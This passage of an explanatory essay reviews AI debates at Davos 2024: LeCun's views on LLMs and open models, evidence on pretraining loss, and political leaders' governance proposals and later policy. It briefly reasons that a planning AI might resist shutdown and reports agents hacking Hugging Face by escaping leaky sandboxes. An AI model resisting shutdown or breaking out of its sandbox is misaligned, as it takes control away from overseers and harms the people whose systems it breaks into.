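LeCun also argued in Paris that AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, that the fear of a takeover was "a projection of human nature on machines", and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". But a machine wouldn't need human nature to resist being switched off. The planner he wants to build would predict the results of its actions, and it could predict that being switched off would stop it from reaching its goal. His last argument works only if developers notice the danger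 in time and all of them stop.

At AI House, LeCun called autoregressive LLMs "intrinsically unsafe" because users can always "jailbreak" them, or talk them out of their safety training. He told the 2025 audience that this was "not particularly dangerous because they're not particularly smart either". By that reasoning, LLMs would become more dangerous as they became more capable.

### LeCun's case for open-source models

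The off switch also fits badly with LeCun's support for open-source models. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, anybody can run a copy that the company can't switch off.

LeCun thought publishing AI research was worthwhile. He told the panel that basic shared technology, such as the software that runs the internet, usually ends up open because openness makes it safer and lets it improve faster. He said AI had advanced so quickly because researchers published their papers and code, and that OpenAI had benefited from this before it "clammed up". He also expected people to get nearly all their digital information through AI assistants, so they would need a choice of assistants for the same reason they need a diverse press.

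None of the other panellists wanted to ban open models, but they didn't all accept LeCun's reasoning. Ng had already opposed a proposed pause in AI development alongside him, as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)* records. Yet Ng pointed out that chip designs are also basic technology, and they are closed. He thought people would have to fight for openness. Gomez, Lee and Koller wanted strong open models but thought companies should be free to keep some of their own closed. At AI House, Tegmark likewise said the choice wasn't between opening "everything or nothing".

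The harder objection concerns misuse. Cyber Valley's *AI House Davos* describes a separate panel that day, also with LeCun, on how open development could allow innovation "without enabling harm". In the Forum interview, he answered that criminals would get the technology anyway, so defenders should keep ahead of them, as Meta did by using AI against disinformation and terrorist propaganda. According to figures he gave later, Meta's systems automatically removed 20 to 25% of hate speech in late 2017 and 96% five years later, though they probably also took down too many legitimate posts.

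That is a good record, but Meta can delete a hateful post after it appears, while defenders don't get a second chance against a biological weapon. LeCun also told his interviewer that "everybody agrees that open source is a good thing". In the same podcast episode, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, said that making powerful AI widely available, possibly through open source, would be "massively destabilising".

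### Were LLMs really saturating?

The most direct evidence came in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that progress in AI came mostly from training better predictors of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and takes the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of this value over many tokens, and lower is better.

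OpenAI put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and said a model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The typical probability of the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

Most of that improvement was recent. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and about seven times faster after that. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, was small.

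So "saturating" was a fair description of pretraining at OpenAI for nearly two years after Davos, but the models kept improving. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, the best score rose from about 145 in March 2025 to about 159 a year later. Much of the progress came from training after pretraining, especially on problems with checkable answers, and from letting models write out their reasoning before answering, as in Ng's pencil-and-paper comparison. LeCun had noticed a real slowdown in pretraining, but he treated it as the limit of the whole approach.

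The jump in 2026 may overstate how fast pretraining is now improving. OpenAI measured loss on a small set of its own code, and the LessWrong user gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then made two years of delayed progress at once. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't support LeCun's claim, because it attributes the flat years to one company's difficulties rather than to a shortage of useful text. Anthropic's loss has been falling too, according to a curve that its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

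LeCun also said in Davos that current systems couldn't reason or plan. But the OpenAI model with a loss of about 0.76 has produced groundbreaking mathematics, and it is hard to see how it could do that without reasoning.

LeCun could answer that such models are no longer the LLMs he was talking about, and he would be partly right, because they use tools, work through long chains of reasoning and learn from trial and error. But they still start from a network that learned to predict the next token, and Pachocki describes the other methods as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that this produces. In 2025 LeCun dismissed such additions as "warts" and predicted that within five years "nobody in their right mind" would use LLMs, at least as the central part of an AI system. That period ends in January 2030, but so far companies are relying on LLMs more.

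### LeCun's position since

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, which is trying to build world models from video. At Davos in January 2026, he said LLMs had succeeded "because language is easy" and complained that the industry was "completely LLM-pilled" (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). Hassabis partly agreed. He thought AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs but gave it a 50% chance of arriving within the decade.

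His criticism of LLMs has become narrower. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he accepted in Seoul in October 2026 that they were excellent at programming and mathematics, which he put down to the predictable sequences involved, but said they lacked an understanding of the physical world. He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, while no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere. This is a much stronger argument than saturation, because a model can practise mathematics millions of times with a computer checking its proofs, and nothing comparable exists for physical tasks such as clearing a dinner table.

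Cadot (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* that later that month LeCun and Randall Balestriero released a study in which, they say, a small model formed a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. That would support his view that the kind of data matters more than model size, though a better picture of the world is still some way from a machine that can plan and act in it.

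LeCun still doesn't fear human extinction. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he wasn't worried "at all". She asked about recent incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. LeCun called them "totally preventable" and blamed "leaky" sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test AI. He may be right about the sandboxes, but the hack weakens his 2025 argument that LLMs weren't dangerous because they weren't smart, since they were smart enough to break into another company.

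## What did Ursula von der Leyen, Li Qiang and other political leaders ask for?

The political leaders at Davos talked about false information, about which countries would profit from AI and about who should write the rules. They mostly left the argument about human-level AI to the scientists.

The leaders differed widely in their power to act on what they said. Li headed China's government but ranked below President Xi Jinping. Von der Leyen's Commission proposes European Union laws and enforces some of them, but can't pass them. António Guterres, as secretary-general of the United Nations, could not bind any country. Viola Amherd was Switzerland's defence minister and held its rotating presidency for 2024, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss president calls for less elitist thinking at WEF* (2024). Jeremy Hunt was Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, in Rishi Sunak's government.

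### Von der Leyen and the risk survey

Von der Leyen (2024) began *Special Address by President von der Leyen at the World Economic Forum* with the Forum's list of dangers. She said the top concern of "the global business community" for the next two years was disinformation and misinformation, "followed closely by polarisation", rather than "conflict or climate".

The list came from the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024), which is based on a survey of people in the Forum's network. The World Economic Forum's *Appendix B* (2024) describes the method. The Forum received 1,852 responses between 4 September and 9 October 2023 and kept 1,490 after removing duplicates and those completed in under two minutes. It asked people to rate the severity of 34 risks from 1 to 7, over two years and over ten. About 1,300 respondents rated at least one risk, and the Forum ranked the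 risks by average score.

| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 1 | 5 |
| Extreme weather | 2 | 1 |
| Societal polarisation | 3 | 9 |
| Armed conflict between states | 5 | Outside the top ten |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 29 | 6 |

Von der Leyen correctly named the top risk in the Forum's survey but got other details wrong. The respondents included academics, officials and people from civil society as well as business leaders. Extreme weather, a climate risk, came second, ahead of polarisation. When the Forum asked which risks were likely to cause a global crisis in 2024, 66% chose extreme weather and 53% chose AI-generated misinformation. The low ranking for conflict may have been out of date by January, because the survey closed two days after Hamas attacked Israel.

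She said later in the address that AI was among the top risks for the next decade, which was accurate. She didn't mention that it ranked 29th for the next two years, according to the World Economic Forum's *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024). Respondents worried much more about what people would do with AI during elections than about AI itself.

### The free-speech objection

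Von der Leyen's remedy for disinformation was the Digital Services Act, an EU law on what large internet platforms must do about the content they spread. Critics object that officials who fight false information have to decide what is false. The World Economic Forum raised the same problem in the report she cited, but she did not mention its warning that governments might control information "based on what they determine to be 'true'", and that press and internet freedom could decline further.

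She did say that everyone in the EU had "the right to speak our mind". The Commission has since told critics that nothing in the law requires platforms to remove lawful posts. Its first fine under the law supports this. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million over misleading verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not over anything users had written.

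That deals with removal better than with less direct pressure. The largest platforms must also reduce "systemic risks" to elections and public debate, and a company that could lose 6% of its worldwide turnover may demote lawful posts to be safe. Critics could point to the address itself, in which von der Leyen offered the audience "some real information" about Ukraine, including that Russia had lost roughly half of its military capabilities. That was an estimate, however well founded, and critics don't want officials to turn estimates into official truth.

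### Did AI fakes disrupt the 2024 elections?

Altman had told Axios that he was nervous about elections, and Max Tegmark had predicted a "year of fakes". Their concerns seemed justified on 21 January, two days after the meeting ended, when voters in New Hampshire got phone calls that used a clone of President Joe Biden's voice to urge them not to vote in the state's primary.

But there were few cases like it. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London counted 16 AI fakes that went viral during Britain's general election and 11 during the European and French elections combined. They found no evidence that these meaningfully affected the results. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the political and social misinformation its fact-checkers identified around the year's major elections.

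For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed a database of AI use in elections and judged that half of the cases weren't meant to deceive. In Venezuela, for example, journalists used AI-generated presenters to protect themselves from the government. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that most of the deceptive cases would have been cheap to produce without AI.

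These studies could count only the fakes that somebody noticed, and Meta was reporting on itself. But fakes that swung a large election would probably have left more traces. The general worry about disinformation proved better founded. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies described a coordinated campaign on TikTok. That campaign seems to have relied much more on networks of accounts and paid promotion than on deepfakes.

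### "Europe must up its game"

Von der Leyen called herself a "tech-optimist" and spent more time on AI's benefits than on its dangers. She said that the global race had begun, that first movers would be rewarded, and that "Europe must up its game". She thought Europe's two advantages were industrial data of "unrivalled quality" and nearly 200,000 software engineers with AI experience, a greater concentration than in the United States or China. She said the EU would give start-ups access to data, text in all EU languages, and public supercomputers for training models.

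She compared this to Microsoft running ChatGPT on its own supercomputers. The comparison overstates what the plan offered, because Microsoft had built machines for OpenAI's use, while European start-ups would have to share theirs with scientists. She also did not say where the start-ups would get funding comparable to the billions of dollars Microsoft had given OpenAI.

Von der Leyen argued that regulation helps business. She said the AI Act built trust by dealing with "high-risk cases", such as identifying people by their faces in real time, and so left companies free to innovate "in all other fields".

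That was a simplified account of the law. The text that negotiators had agreed in December 2023 sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, including most real-time facial recognition by police in public places, and sets requirements for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. It also requires companies to label deepfakes and places duties on the developers of general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, because the law presumes that these models pose a systemic risk. The Act therefore covers both the models and their uses, the "both ends" that Nadella had asked for. Von der Leyen didn't mention the rules on models, though these affected OpenAI and its rivals the most.

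### Li Qiang's red line

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) recorded that Li spoke about AI governance after his address, when Klaus Schwab questioned him. In the full text of the address, AI appears once, in a list of technologies that Chinese companies were adopting. His five proposals were about the economy, and the World Economic Forum's *Chinese Premier Li Qiang Lays Out Proposals for Rebuilding Global Trust* (2024) doesn't mention AI governance. So the "red line" was part of a reply and not one of his prepared proposals, though news reports generally placed his remarks on AI in the address, as did Whiting on the Forum's own website.

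Li Qiang called AI "a double-edged sword" that could advance industry and science but also posed risks to security and ethics. He said people must control machines and not the other way round, according to Caixin Global's *China Premier Says Humans Must Control Machines in AI Development* (2024). Business Recorder quoted him as saying that there should be "a red line that must not be crossed" and that AI should benefit "the overwhelming majority of mankind". He also warned against "camp-based division or confrontation".

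Li didn't say where the line was. It could rule out AI that copies itself, AI that launches weapons or AI that embarrasses a government, and each of these would need a different kind of inspection. He also didn't say who would check or what would happen to a country that crossed the line. He mentioned Shanghai's expert committee on AI ethics, but the newsletter AI Safety in China pointed out that the city had set up its committees by 2022 and that Li announced no new policy.

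Li's appeal for unity makes more sense given that the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. If countries took his advice and avoided forming rival camps, China would be able to buy the chips. In his address, Li said technology should not become "a means to restrict or contain the development of other countries". At a separate session the same day, Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, defended the restrictions as "not a technology blockade". He said they were meant to stop rivals from using American technology against the United States (Thomet and Akkoc, 2024, *In Davos, Chinese premier takes aim at trade 'barriers'*).

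Li's own government also used trade to put pressure on other countries. When Schwab asked von der Leyen about China, she called its new export controls on gallium, germanium and graphite "not trust-building" (von der Leyen, 2024, *Ursula von der Leyen's speech to Davos in full*). Manufacturers need gallium and germanium for some kinds of chip.

Li's idea may have merit even though he had an interest in promoting it. Countries that fear losing a race have a reason to skip safety work, so less rivalry could make AI safer. But a country can't easily trust a rival to respect a limit that nobody has defined.

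### Guterres, Amherd and Hunt

Guterres used the most alarming language, warning in *At Davos Forum, Secretary-General Warns of Global Norms Collapsing* of the "serious, even existential threats" posed by "runaway climate chaos" and by "the runaway development" of AI "without guard rails". Whiting shortened this to an "existential threat" from AI alone, which sounds more definite. The harms Guterres named were inequality and companies that pursued profit with "a clear disregard for human rights, personal privacy, and social impact", and he didn't describe how AI might end humanity.

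Guterres also said that every new version of generative AI increased the risk of serious unintended consequences. Altman argued almost the opposite that week, saying that society learns to handle the technology through successive releases. Both could be right if each release adds some danger and also teaches people something. Guterres wanted governments to work with companies to manage the risks of current systems and monitor future harms. He thought the UN should have "a central convening role", and he wanted poorer countries to get access to the technology.

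Amherd (2024) spoke briefly about AI in *Opening address by President Viola Amherd at the WEF Annual Meeting*. She warned that it made false information seem more credible and said Switzerland was "particularly committed" to global governance of AI, but she didn't say what that should involve.

Alexandre Fasel, a Swiss state secretary, launched the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) to develop and test AI models for humanitarian aid and the UN's development goals. He said that AI could increase inequality because many countries lacked the resources to use it. ICAIN does not regulate AI, but it was one of the few things leaders announced that week that did not require rival governments to agree.

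Hunt, who spoke on Altman's panel, asked for a "light touch" because strict rules at such an early stage could "kill the golden goose", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He hoped AI would shorten the wait for a vaccine in the next pandemic from a year to a month and make public services cheap enough to cut taxes. He also said that ChatGPT had given him the wrong answer that Jeremy Hunt was not Chancellor of the Exchequer, and that the answer did not change when he corrected it.

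He wanted to be sure that a "rogue actor" couldn't use AI to build nuclear weapons, but the only measure he cited was the previous autumn's AI Safety Summit. A government can regulate most uses of AI lightly and still be strict about weapons, but he didn't say what the strict rules would be.

Fareed Zakaria asked Hunt about an interview in which he had reportedly said that the West must win an AI war against China. Hunt replied that this "probably mischaracterizes" his point. He said that global standards should reflect "liberal democratic values", but that governments had to talk to China, or AI might become a tool in a superpower race "with much of the energy put into weapons". Li would have agreed about the talks but is unlikely to have agreed about the values, since China's rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values".

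### How the proposals compared

| Speaker | What the rules would cover | Who would enforce them | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen | Risky uses of AI, and how platforms handle content | The Commission and national authorities | EU law, with fines |
| Li | Whatever lay beyond an undefined red line | Not specified | "Must not be crossed", but with no stated penalty |
| Guterres | Risks of current AI and future harms | Governments, with the UN bringing them together | Voluntary cooperation |
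| Amherd | Not specified | Not specified | A statement of support |
| Hunt | As little as possible for now, with attention to weapons | Not specified | Light rules and diplomacy |

Only von der Leyen was describing rules that a court could enforce. The AI Act applies only to the EU market, but it covers foreign companies that sell there, so its effects go well beyond the EU. It exempts military AI, however, and so leaves out almost all of the superpower arms race that Hunt feared.

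### What governments did afterwards

Negotiators had reached a deal on the AI Act five weeks before Davos, so the meeting was not responsible for the law. The European Parliament approved it in March 2024 and the member states did so in May. It came into force that August. Its bans took effect in February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025.

The requirements for high-risk uses were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025, von der Leyen's Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. At Davos she had said these rules would help companies innovate. The proposal suggests her Commission had come to see them at least partly as a burden.

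Von der Leyen had already promised start-ups access to supercomputers in September 2023, four months before Davos. Eight days after her Davos address, the Commission proposed "AI factories" built around the supercomputers.

China had also set out its position before the meeting, when Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and it put more effort into the issue afterwards. In March 2024 it co-sponsored a US-initiated UN resolution on AI, according to AI Safety in China. In Shanghai that July, Li called for "an international mechanism with universal participation" and free trade in equipment, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024). A year later he proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and his government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan. In July 2026 Xi gave the keynote at the Shanghai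 conference himself, according to CCTV News' *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026).

Chinese leaders still preferred metaphors to definitions. *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance* (Cao, 2025) reports that Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, said at Davos in 2025 that a driver on a fast road can't confidently press the accelerator without control of the brakes. Leading Chinese and Western researchers were more specific in a joint statement on red lines in March 2024, which the newsletter also reported. They wanted to rule out AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, helps people build weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks or deceives its makers. Li had also spoken of red lines, but so had many others, and there is no sign that the researchers got the phrase from him.

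The rivalry he complained about has deepened. In November 2026 the United States extended its chip controls to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Guterres's proposals have the clearest link to later action. He told the Davos audience that a UN summit that September would take up a Global Digital Compact. Governments adopted the compact there and agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue. The UN General Assembly set up both in August 2025. However, he had been working on the plan before Davos. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can order a company or a country to do anything. At Davos in 2025 he was still warning about the "ungoverned expansion" of AI, according to the United Nations.

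Britain has moved furthest from what its representative said in Davos. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

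Burnham's call sounds much like Li's reply to Schwab, but there is no record that one led to the other. Burnham leads a different party from Hunt's, and events in 2026 gave him enough reasons of his own. He has gone further than Li by listing what countries would have to disclose and check. He has not yet said what would happen to a country that refused. He has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law.
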